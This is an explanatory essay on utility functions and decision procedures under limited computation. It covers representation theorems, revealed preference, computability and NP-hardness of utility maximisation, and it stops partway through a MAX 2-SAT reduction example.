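# Representing utility functions and usable decision procedures under limited computation

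## Two different claims about a decision-maker

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. Its central tool is the utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use utility functions to describe the choices of people, firms, animals and machines, and they often call an agent rational when its choices maximise a utility function. Such a description can be accurate without showing how the agent makes its choices, or whether anything with limited time and memory could make them.

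Suppose a small foundation has two advisers. In each funding round it receives a few applications, has money for one, and asks both advisers which to pick. In 200 rounds they have never disagreed. The lookup adviser keeps a binder in which each line lists a set of applications and the name of one of them. This adviser finds the line that matches the round and reads out the name. The calculating adviser instead estimates how many households each project would help and how likely it is to succeed, multiplies the two numbers, and names the project with the highest result. Someone who saw only the 200 sets of applications and the 200 answers could not tell the advisers apart.

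The set of options an agent faces on one occasion is a menu; here, a menu is the applications in one round. The calculating adviser's arithmetic is a simple case of expected utility, the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If option *a* leads to outcome *o* with probability p(o | a), and u(o) is the utility of that outcome, then

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes.

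Suppose repairing a well is certain to help 100 households, while a new clinic has an even chance of helping 300 and otherwise helps nobody. If utility is the number of households helped, the well scores 100 and the clinic scores ½ × 300 + ½ × 0 = 150, so the clinic is the better choice. A more cautious foundation might put the utility of helping 100 households at 10, of helping 300 at 15 and of helping nobody at 0. The well then scores 10 and the clinic 7.5. The better choice changes even though the facts are the same, because utilities represent how much the chooser prefers one outcome to another and need not count anything in the world.

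A decision procedure is the sequence of steps an agent follows to get from a description of its options to a choice, such as finding a line in a binder or multiplying and comparing. A representation is a utility function whose maximisation yields the same choices the agent makes, whatever goes on inside the agent. A utility function equal to the number of households helped, maximised on average, represents the lookup adviser's 200 choices exactly as well as the calculating adviser's, although the lookup adviser does no multiplication.

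One might make three claims about an adviser. Fit is the claim that some utility function represents the adviser's choices. Computation is the claim that the adviser works out the values of that function and picks the option with the highest. Feasibility is the claim that some procedure could make those choices with a practical amount of time and memory, whether or not the adviser uses it. Fit and computation are easy to confuse because the verb "maximise" is used for both. Fit is true of both advisers, but only one of them computes utilities.

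Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Choices alone can show whether a utility function fits them. If an adviser picks the well over the clinic, the clinic over a library and the library over the well, no assignment of numbers to the three options will reproduce those choices. Representation theorems prove that choices meeting certain conditions do have a representation. A claim about computation needs evidence about what goes on inside the adviser, or about how the adviser handles cases outside the record. Feasibility is a mathematical question about the choices themselves, so one could answer it without studying the adviser.

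The difference between fitting the record and computing a utility function shows when a school in the next district applies. The binder has no line for the school, while the calculating adviser does the usual sum. The record does not settle which sum that is, however. If all past applications came from inside the district, a utility function that counts every household and one that counts only households inside the district both fit all 200 rounds, but they give different values for the school. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) point out in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* that theories of the mind face the same difficulty, because several functions are consistent with any limited set of observed behaviour and only one of them extends correctly to the rest.

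### What an agent computes, and how

Cognitive scientists have a standard vocabulary for this from David Marr, a vision researcher who proposed in 1982 that a full explanation of a mental capacity works at three levels. As van Rooij and colleagues describe them, a computational-level theory specifies the function that the capacity carries out, meaning which output goes with each input. An algorithmic-level theory specifies a finite series of steps that produces the right output for every input. An implementational-level theory describes the physical parts, such as nerve cells, that carry out the steps. Two clerks who alphabetize exam papers may produce identical piles even if one inserts each paper into its place and the other first sorts by initial letter. Their work is the same at the computational level but different at the algorithmic level. Marr advised researchers to begin with what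 a system does, because he thought an algorithm is easier to understand once one knows what problem it solves.

Marr's term "computational level" can mislead, because a theory at that level does not commit anyone to a particular series of computations. Theories of rational action are often at this level. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) write the classical theory as a problem whose input is the agent's representation of its situation together with the candidate actions, and whose output is an action that maximises expected utility relative to that representation. The agent does not have to multiply probabilities by utilities to meet this specification. But meeting it takes much more than fitting a past record, because the specification covers every situation the agent could represent.

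Rich and colleagues hold that a theory of what the mind computes is plausible only if a brain could run an algorithm that produces the outputs the theory predicts. A psychologist may propose such a theory without saying which steps people take. But if no such algorithm exists, people are not producing those outputs across the full range of inputs, and the theory is wrong about what they do.

### Tractable and NP-hard problems

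Whether a procedure is usable depends on how many steps it takes. If the foundation grows so that it can fund any combination of applications, it must say yes or no to each one. With 30 applications, there are 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second needs about a second to check them all, but each additional application doubles that time. Using the binder doesn't avoid this growth. If each of 30 regular applicants may or may not apply in a given round, the binder needs about 1.07 billion lines, and somebody has to work out what to write on each one.

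Computer scientists call a problem tractable when some procedure solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. The table compares how long n³ and 2^n steps take on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

| Size of input (n) | n³ steps | Time | 2^n steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27,000 | 0.00003 seconds | 1.07 billion | 1 second |
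| 60 | 216,000 | 0.0002 seconds | 1.15 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 seconds | 1.27 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

A huge number of combinations does not by itself make a problem hard. The number of possible routes on a road map also grows very quickly as the map gets larger, yet a textbook procedure finds the shortest route between every pair of n towns in about n³ steps. It builds long routes out of short ones without listing every possible route.

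For many other problems nobody knows such a shortcut. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up each of its 44,850 pairs, but no known method for finding such a group is significantly faster than trying all of them. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, in polynomial time, and the class P contains those it can also solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard when it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a tractable method for it would yield a tractable method for the whole class. Maximising expected utility is NP-hard in its general form, according to Rich and colleagues, although particular kinds of utility function make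 it much easier.

### What a hardness result assumes

A proof that a problem is NP-hard rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. As of December 2026, nobody has proved or refuted it. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for believing it. The first is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast way to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The second, which he finds more compelling, is that a fast method for that problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP.

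Neither reason is a proof, and two related conjectures were refuted in autumn 2026. Researchers had widely believed that finding the shortest routes between every pair of places on a map with n places could not take substantially fewer than n³ steps, but Anthropic produced an algorithm that takes about n^2.9995. The more significant refutation was of the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve three yes-or-no variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n log log n / √(log n).

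The running time of that algorithm still grows faster than any polynomial, so it doesn't refute P ≠ NP. The refuted conjectures also lacked the support that Gasarch values most, a theorem tying them to all of NP. In 2014 van Rooij and colleagues wrote that every algorithm for an NP-hard function takes exponentially growing time, but 3-SAT is NP-hard and now has a faster algorithm. It is still safe to say that, if P ≠ NP, the worst-case time for an NP-hard problem grows faster than any polynomial.

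Other news from the same season favours the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. Since the late 1970s, theorists had treated this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP as an easier problem to tackle first. The proofs show that computing the permanent, a quantity defined on a square grid of numbers, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. They do not carry over to P ≠ NP itself.

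Even if P ≠ NP, a hardness result describes how the work grows over all inputs, so it cannot show that any single case is out of reach. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard, and the best methods that work for every map still take roughly 2^n steps for n places. For 24,978 places, that is far more steps than any computer could perform. But Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that on 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was later proved to be the shortest. The proof took researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. Fortnow makes the general point in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while existing programs work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could be true through an algorithm too slow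 to use.

A feasible procedure certainly exists for the 200 rounds on record, because a binder could list the choice for each one. The claim that a feasible procedure exists is therefore informative only if it specifies the range of menus the procedure must handle. An NP-hardness proof is strong evidence that no procedure makes the best choice quickly on every menu of every size, but we may learn little from it about the menus the foundation will face.

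### Simon's two kinds of rationality

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, used the problem of limited computation to distinguish two kinds of rationality. *From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976) calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the conditions the agent faces. Given the goals, the environment alone determines the right answer, and how the agent reaches it doesn't matter. Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional limits at known prices. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation", so it depends on the process. An agent can be rational in both senses when choosing the diet, because a standard routine finds the cheapest one. The two can differ in the travelling salesman problem, because a shortest tour exists but there are too many tours for any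 computer to try them all. Simon saw no point in prescribing a best solution that no procedure can find with acceptable effort, and concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions. The Swedish tour suggests that Simon underestimated what computers can do, though it took 85 years of processing, which is impractical for everyday choices.

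Simon also noticed that some choices reveal far more than others about the procedure behind them. When people are offered a quarter or a dime, we can easily predict which they will take, so we learn little from their choice about how they think. The advisers' 200 unanimous answers are uninformative for the same reason. Mistakes are more revealing, as in experiments where people guess the next symbol in a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the symbols are X. Always guessing X would be right 70 per cent of the time, but almost nobody does that. People look for a pattern and end up guessing X about as often as it occurs, which makes them right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. This shortfall is a clue to the procedure they are using. Researchers could study the thinking of chess experts more closely. Simon reports that these experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches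 before a move and stop searching when they find a move that is good enough.

Chess players agree on what winning is, but a family doctor often has to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. Suppose an experienced doctor, whom colleagues regard as wise, makes decisions consistent enough for some utility function to fit them all. An observer could then describe the doctor as maximising that function, just as an observer could describe the lookup adviser as maximising the number of households helped. The doctor might be searching for the highest value, following a few well-chosen rules, or noticing when a case is unfamiliar and asking for help, and accounts of wisdom differ over which of these matters. If a utility function can represent wise judgement, does that make the judgement optimisation?

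## How a utility function is constructed from choices

An observer who knew enough of the doctor's choices might be able to write down a utility function that fits them. There are two classic ways to do this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences among gambles, and Sydney Afriat started from a list of purchases. In both constructions, the theorist works out the utilities from the choices, so a utility function can exist even if the agent never used one.

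### From preferences among lotteries

Suppose the doctor ranks full recovery above partial relief, and partial relief above no improvement. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, but so do 100, 2 and 1. Ordinalist economists concluded that utility is only a ranking, in which case averaging utilities makes no sense. However, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits Frank Ramsey with pointing out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking. Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Morgenstern in 1944.

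Their theorem is about lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a treatment that brings full recovery 60 per cent of the time and otherwise no improvement is a lottery. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The agent's preferences have to meet three conditions:

- Ranking: the agent can compare any two lotteries, with ties allowed, and if P is at least as good as Q and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
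- Independence: if the agent prefers P to Q, the agent also prefers "P with probability α, otherwise R" to "Q with probability α, otherwise R", for any lottery R and any α above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and some other mixture of P and R is worse than Q.

Under independence, for example, a doctor who prefers surgery to drugs still prefers surgery after learning that the patient has a 30 per cent chance of moving away before either treatment can start. Continuity excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others.

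*A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild) states that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent finds P at least as good as Q exactly when P's expected utility is at least as high as Q's.

The proof constructs the function by calibration. It assigns a utility of 0 to no improvement and 1 to full recovery. The doctor then chooses between partial relief for certain and an operation that brings full recovery with probability p and otherwise no improvement. The doctor prefers the operation at p = 0.9 but partial relief at p = 0.5. The conditions guarantee exactly one probability at which the doctor is indifferent. If that probability is 0.7, the utility of partial relief is 0.7.

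Suppose a new drug brings full recovery with probability 0.5, partial relief with probability 0.4 and no improvement with probability 0.1. Independence lets us replace partial relief with the operation the doctor considers equally good, which turns the drug into a lottery with a 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78 chance of full recovery and otherwise no improvement. This chance is also the drug's expected utility, and the averaging follows from the construction because each utility is itself a probability.

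The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the expected values of u represent the agent's preferences, so do those of u′ = a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function's do. On a scale from 0 to 100, partial relief would score 70. As with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, saying that one outcome has twice the utility of another is meaningless, but ratios of differences are the same on every scale. For this doctor, the step from no improvement to partial relief is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, as large as the step from partial relief to full recovery. That ratio describes which risks the doctor would accept, not necessarily how strongly the doctor feels about the outcomes.

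Other formulas can represent the same preferences if we don't require them to take an average. For example, if v = 2^u, we can raise the v of each outcome to the power of its probability and multiply the results. The product equals 2 to the power of the expected utility, so it ranks all lotteries in the same order. The doctor's choices between lotteries therefore can't show whether the doctor maximises an average or a product.

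The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make a similar point about Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. An agent could satisfy Savage's conditions yet have beliefs and desires quite different from the derived probabilities and utilities. The notes suggest that expected utility may still be the best explanation of such preferences, but this does not follow from the theorem. In *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory*, DRMacIver (2021) argues that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem loses information, because nobody can reconstruct the original decision procedure from the theorem's output.

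### From a record of purchases

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions cover every possible lottery, and no one could observe that many preferences. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of a shopper's purchases. For each purchase t, the record lists the prices p_t and the bundle of goods bought, x_t. The cost of the bundle is p_t · x_t, the sum of each good's price times its quantity.

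A shopper who buys one bundle when another would have cost no more reveals a preference for the bundle they bought. If the other bundle would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought that bundle and a little more of everything. If a shopper's purchases reveal a preference for x_1 over x_2, for x_2 over x_3, and a strict preference for x_3 over x_1, then a utility function that rises with the quantity of goods would have to rank x_1 above itself, so no such function fits the purchases. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is the condition that purchases contain no such cycles.

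Afriat proved that cycles are the only obstacle. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, present the theorem, a record satisfies GARP if and only if we can find a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × p_t · (x_s − x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle in purchase t, and λ_t is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper at the time. The last part, p_t · (x_s − x_t), is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices of purchase t. Once we have these numbers, the following function fits the record:

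U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of u_t + λ_t × p_t · (x − x_t).

For the bundle x_t, the term for purchase t is u_t, and the inequalities ensure that no other term is smaller, so U(x_t) = u_t. Any other bundle x that the shopper could have afforded costs no more than x_t, so its term for purchase t is at most u_t. Since U(x) is the smallest of the terms, it is also at most u_t, which means x scores no higher than the bundle the shopper bought.

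Afriat's function gives less information than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which uses Afriat's theorem to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, notes that the function is only ordinal. Any transformation of it that keeps the bundles in the same order fits the purchases equally well, and functions that order the bundles differently may also fit.

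### Two shoppers who follow rules

Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper buys four apples and one pear, or (4,1) for short. Later, when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, the same shopper buys (1,4). Each purchase costs 6, and each time the other bundle would have cost 9. The shopper has revealed no preference between the two bundles, so the record contains no cycle. Afriat's inequalities hold if both values of u are 0 and both values of λ are 1, because each inequality then reduces to 0 ≤ 3. The formula gives

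U(a,b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b) − 6,

where a is the number of apples and b the number of pears. At the first prices, no bundle that costs 6 or less has a U above 0, and (4,1) scores exactly 0. The same is true of (1,4) at the second prices. Some other affordable bundles tie with the shopper's purchases, which Afriat's theorem allows.

The shopper actually follows a rule, buying four of the cheaper fruit and one of the more expensive, and doesn't calculate U. We need different prices to distinguish following this rule from maximizing U. If apples cost 1, pears cost 3 and the shopper has 7 to spend, the affordable bundle with the highest U is (7,0), where U = 1, but the shopper buys (4,1), where U = 0.

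Anyone who had used U to predict the shopper would now be wrong, but they could fit another function. Setting u = 0 and λ = 1 for the third purchase as well adds a third term to the formula:

U₂(a,b) = min(a + 2b − 6, 2a + b − 6, a + 3b − 7).

At the new prices (4,1) and (7,0) both score 0, and nothing affordable scores higher, so U₂ fits all three purchases. The next set of prices might well require a fourth term. But one function fits the rule at every pair of unequal prices:

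V(a,b) = min(a − 1, b − 1, a + b − 5).

A bundle scores 0 or more on V only if it has at least one of each fruit and at least five in total. The cheapest such bundle always has four of the cheaper fruit and one of the more expensive one. If the shopper has just enough money for that bundle, it is the only one they can afford that scores 0 or more.

| Price of apples and pears | Money | Shopper buys | Highest U | Highest V |
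|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | (4,1) | (4,1), tied with others such as (6,0) | (4,1) |
| 2 and 1 | 6 | (1,4) | (1,4), tied with others such as (0,6) | (1,4) |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | (4,1) | (7,0) | (4,1) |

V represents the shopper's choices on all these menus, including ones they have never faced. This does not mean that the shopper computes V, since they only have to see which price is lower.

Consider a shopper with the opposite habit, who buys four of the more expensive fruit and one of the cheaper, perhaps because they take a high price as a sign of quality. When apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, they pay 9 for (1,4) although (4,1) would have cost 6. When the prices are swapped, they pay 9 for (4,1) although (1,4) would have cost 6. They have revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, so no utility function that rises with quantity fits their purchases. This habit is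 as easy to follow as the first, so a usable procedure can still produce choices that have no such representation.

### Consistent preferences with no utility function

The quality-seeker's choices contradict each other, but even consistent preferences can lack a utility function. Suppose a doctor always prefers the treatment with longer survival and considers comfort only when survival is exactly equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no assignment of real numbers represents these preferences if survival and comfort can both vary continuously.

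Dean proves in *Utility Maximization 2* that no utility function can represent a preference that ranks options by length of survival first and uses comfort only to break ties. Suppose such a function u exists, and consider two levels of comfort, 1 and 2. For any length of survival a, u(a,2) must be greater than u(a,1), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. If b is longer than a, then u(b,1) must be greater than u(a,2), so the gaps for different lengths of survival never overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as lengths of survival. But length of survival can take any value in a range of real numbers, and there are more of these than fractions, so u cannot exist.

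Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, argues that having a utility function is a poor test of whether preferences are easy to describe or act on. Debreu's preferences require one criterion for each quantity, and the agent can stop at the first one that separates the options. Mandler instead counts the yes-or-no criteria an agent needs. A ranking with 1,000 levels contains 499,500 pairs of levels, but ten criteria can generate it, since 2^10 = 1,024.

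Debreu's result depends on the quantities being continuous. If the doctor counts survival in whole days and rates comfort from 0 to 9, then 10 × days + comfort represents the preferences exactly. Dean shows that a utility function exists whenever we can put the options in a numbered list, because we can go down the list and give each option a number that places it correctly among the earlier ones.

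When the options are lotteries, however, 10 × days + comfort also fails to represent the doctor's preferences. Suppose the doctor compares average survival first and uses average comfort only to break ties. The doctor would then give up a point of comfort for a one-in-a-thousand chance of an extra day, although that chance adds only 0.01 to the expected score and the lost comfort subtracts 1. A larger weight on days fails in the same way, because the doctor would make the same trade for an even smaller chance. These preferences violate continuity, so no utility function can represent them by its expected value.

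Lexicographic preferences over continuous quantities are also hard for a program to follow. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, model a consumer as a computer program that calculates real numbers to as many digits as it needs. Even if two lengths of survival agree to a million digits, they may differ at a later one, so the program can never establish that they are equal and go on to compare comfort. Richter and Wong prove that any preference a program can compute is continuous, meaning that a strict preference survives sufficiently small changes in the quantities. They also prove that every such preference has a utility function that a program can compute.

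A doctor who behaved as Debreu described would therefore have to make infinitely precise comparisons. Real doctors round, and their rounded preferences among outcomes that are certain have a utility function. So we learn little about practical choosers from Debreu's proof, and the quality-seeking shopper is a better example of an easy procedure that no utility function represents.

### Utility functions that no program computes

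A utility function can also exist when no procedure could make the choices it represents. Suppose there is a ticket for every possible computer program, which pays a dollar if the program eventually stops and nothing if it runs forever. An agent who cares only about money has to choose between a ticket and fifty cents in cash. Utilities of 1 for a ticket that pays, 0 for one that doesn't and ½ for the cash represent the agent's preferences. If the agent ranks lotteries by their average utility, its preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. But a program that always made the right choice could be used to determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every program, however much time or memory it has.

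Kramer showed in 1974 that very simple machines, with a fixed number of internal states, cannot carry out certain rational choices. Lewis (1981) proved in *Recursive Rational Choice* that general-purpose computers cannot do so either when the options form the continuous sets that economists often assume, and concluded that economists should distinguish between representing a rational choice and realising it by computation.

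Richter and Wong write in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, "I can't use a preference that I can't compute." Being able to compute the utility of every option is not always enough to find the best one. In their 1996 paper, they cite examples of utility functions that a program can compute but for which no computable bundle is the best within the budget. They prove that this cannot happen if any mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two, an assumption economists commonly make about consumers.

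Another response is to change what utility is a function of. Suppose an agent wants to press a button as late as possible but considers never pressing it the worst outcome. A utility function over complete, infinite histories can easily represent this preference. But a program that reads a history one day at a time can never assign a value to a history in which nobody presses the button, because the press might still come on a later day. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* keeps expected utility but argues that an agent's utility need not be a computable function of complete descriptions of the world.

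Finding the utility function is also a computational problem for observers. The classical proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that there is a probability at which the doctor is indifferent between partial relief and the operation, but it gives no general method for calculating that probability. Lopez-Wild shows that a program can compute the utility function if a program can list everything the agent strictly prefers to any given simple lottery and everything the agent likes less. The program compares an outcome with one simple lottery after another, and the answers narrow the range in which the outcome's utility can lie. Lopez-Wild leaves open how long this would take.

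### The triviality objection

The quality-seeking shopper had no representation only because we required utility to rise with quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without a requirement like this, a constant function fits every possible record. If all bundles have the same utility, nothing the shopper could have afforded is better than what they bought.

A constant function leaves every option tied, but we can easily construct one that ranks the agent's choice above every alternative by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. This works even for an adviser who picks the well over the clinic, the clinic over the library and the library over the well, provided we treat "choosing the well when the alternative was the clinic" and "choosing the well when the alternative was the library" as different outcomes. The same method could describe a falling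 stone as maximising utility, so we learn nothing about an agent from hearing that it maximises some utility function.

In the online discussion *Nope. Humans do have utility functions*, one participant defends functions like this by arguing that anyone could build a utility maximiser that does the same things as the agent. Another replies that the machine would have to contain a copy of the agent, see what the copy does, assign that action a utility of 1 and then perform it. The critic calls the assignment "a uselessly spinning cog" because it plays no part in selecting the action. V is different because we can use it to work out what the first shopper will buy at new prices without asking the shopper.

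Most economists accept that unrestricted utility functions are trivial, so they limit which functions count. If utility may depend only on the bundle and must rise with quantity, two purchases are enough to refute the claim that the quality-seeker maximises utility. Real consumers can fail this test too. Boodaghians and Vetta note in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* that real purchase records typically contain cycles.

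Economists often assume that utility is concave, which roughly means that each additional unit of a good adds no more than the one before. This assumption does not make the test stricter. Afriat's formula always produces a concave function, so any record that fits an increasing function also fits an increasing, concave one. Requiring the function to be smooth as well does make the test stricter. The first shopper bought (4,1) when a pear cost twice as much as an apple and again when it cost three times as much. At the best affordable bundle, the rate at which a smooth function trades pears for apples has to match the ratio of their prices, and at (4,1) it cannot be both two and three. Someone who allowed only smooth, concave functions would therefore have to conclude after the third purchase that the shopper was not maximising utility. U₂ and V fit because they have a kink at (4,1).

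Even if we limit which utility functions are allowed, we can't infer one from an agent's choices without also assuming how the agent uses it. A shopper who maximises U makes the same purchases as one who minimises −U. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for AI systems that try to learn what people want from their behaviour. It cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler models of human decision-making cannot rule out that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences as much as they can. Researchers who fit utility functions to the choices of language models have to make similar assumptions.

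### The cost of testing for a representation

The difficulty of computing whether a record of choices has a utility representation varies greatly, but for one shopper it is easy. Boodaghians and Vetta describe the test as drawing an arrow from each bundle to every bundle that the shopper has revealed to be less preferred, then looking for loops. Another way is to search directly for numbers that satisfy Afriat's inequalities. With N purchases, there are 2N unknowns and about N² inequalities, and standard linear programming methods can solve this in polynomial time.

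Since most real records fail, researchers usually want to know how badly they fail. *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, compares three measures. Afriat's index is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear when we count a purchase as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. For the quality-seeker, who spent 9 when the other bundle cost 6, the index is 2/3. The paper gives a tractable method for computing it. Varian's index allows a different fraction for each purchase, and computing it is NP-hard. The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest set of purchases that contains no contradiction. Unless P = NP, no tractable method can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor of the correct one.

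The hardness proofs of Cherchye and colleagues use as many goods as there are purchases. Boodaghians and Vetta studied how many goods are needed to make it hard to find the smallest set of purchases whose removal leaves a consistent record. With two goods, every cycle includes a pair of purchases that contradict each other directly, as the quality-seeker's do, and a tractable method finds the smallest set whose removal breaks up all such pairs. With three goods, longer cycles can occur without any such pair, and the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

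With several agents, even testing whether any preferences could explain the observed choices can be hard. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player could do better by changing only their own action. Galambos (2019), in *Descriptive complexity and revealed preference theory*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether the players' observed choices in a set of games could all be Nash equilibria for some preferences. Galambos concludes from this that Nash equilibrium has no counterpart to the simple no-cycles condition that economists use for a single consumer.

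These results describe how much computation the observer needs, not how much the agent needs. Players might settle into an equilibrium by habit even though an observer would need an impractically long time to test the record of their games. Conversely, an observer may quickly confirm that a shopper's record passes Afriat's test, even though some of the utility functions that fit the record are very hard to maximise. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved, however, that such a record also fits a utility function that is easy to maximise.

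## When maximising a utility function takes too long

Each of the foundation's advisers chose one project from a short list. When an agent has to make hundreds of decisions at once, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of decisions, even if every list is short. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) finds that an agent could maximise only a narrow class of utility functions in a reasonable time, and argues that agents whose goals fall outside this class can do better by making choices that no utility function represents.

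### Many decisions at once

Suppose the foundation is buying 30 backup generators for a hospital, and each comes in two models. How much power a model supplies depends on the weather. The outcome is a list of 30 numbers, x₁ to x₃₀, giving the power each generator supplies. A catalogue describing all 60 models fits on a few pages, but there are more than a billion ways to choose one model for each generator.

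Camara calls a menu of this kind a product menu. The agent can combine any option for one decision with any option for the others, so the decisions don't share a budget. With n decisions, k options for each and m possible kinds of weather, the length of the description is proportional to n × k × m, while the number of combinations is k^n.

The agent in this model is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of a computer program. It reads a description of a menu and writes out a choice. Its choices are tractable if it makes them in polynomial time, and Camara calls them rational if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function. The machine must handle every product menu and every two-option menu. Its choices from the two-option menus determine the utility function except for its scale, just as the doctor's choices between partial relief and the operation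 determined the utility of partial relief.

Maximising can be hard even when utilities are easy to calculate. If the hospital needs only one working generator, the utility of an outcome is the largest of the 30 numbers, which is easy to find, but choosing among a billion combinations is still difficult.

### Decisions an agent can make separately

The task is easy if the utility function is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum with one term for each decision:

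u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the agent can choose each generator separately. That takes 60 evaluations instead of a billion. Economists call this narrow bracketing. It maximises expected utility on every product menu if the utility function is additively separable, but may fail otherwise.

Camara's first theorem is about symmetric utility functions, which don't depend on which decision produced which result. An investor who values a dollar from one asset the same as a dollar from any other has such a function. The theorem shows that maximising the expected value of a symmetric function is NP-hard whenever the function isn't additively separable, so an agent can't do it tractably in those cases if P ≠ NP.

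This rules out most of the investors in economics textbooks. A symmetric function is additively separable only if, for any amounts a and b and any fixed results in the other decisions,

u(a, a, …) + u(b, b, …) = u(a, b, …) + u(b, a, …).

Suppose the investor cares only about total income, so that u is some function f of the total. If the other assets pay nothing, the condition becomes f(2a) + f(2b) = 2 × f(a + b). The value of f halfway between two incomes must then be the average of its values at those incomes, and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are straight lines. An investor with a straight-line f is risk-neutral, and so indifferent between 50 dollars for certain and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. A cautious investor whose utility is the square root of total income fails the condition. With a = 0 and b = 1, the left side is √0 + √2, or about 1.41, and the right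 side is 2. If P ≠ NP, no tractable procedure makes this investor's best choice on every product menu.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a menu

To prove that a choice problem is hard, Camara shows that anyone who could solve it quickly could also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be NP-hard. In MAX 2-SAT, the input is a list of conditions that each involve two yes-or-no variables, and the task is to set the variables so that as many conditions as possible hold. Here is a small example with variables A, B and C:

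1. A is yes or B is yes.
2. A is no or C is yes.
3. B is no or C is no.
4. A is yes or C is no.

To turn this into a menu, we create one generator for each variable and one kind of weather for each condition. All four kinds of weather are equally likely. Each generator comes in a "yes" model and a "no" model. A model works in a given kind of weather exactly when its answer alone makes the matching condition true.

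| Generator | "Yes" model works in | "No" model works in |
|---|---|---|
| A | weather 1 and 4 | weather 2 |
| B | weather 1 | weather 3 |
| C | weather 2 | weather 3 and 4 |

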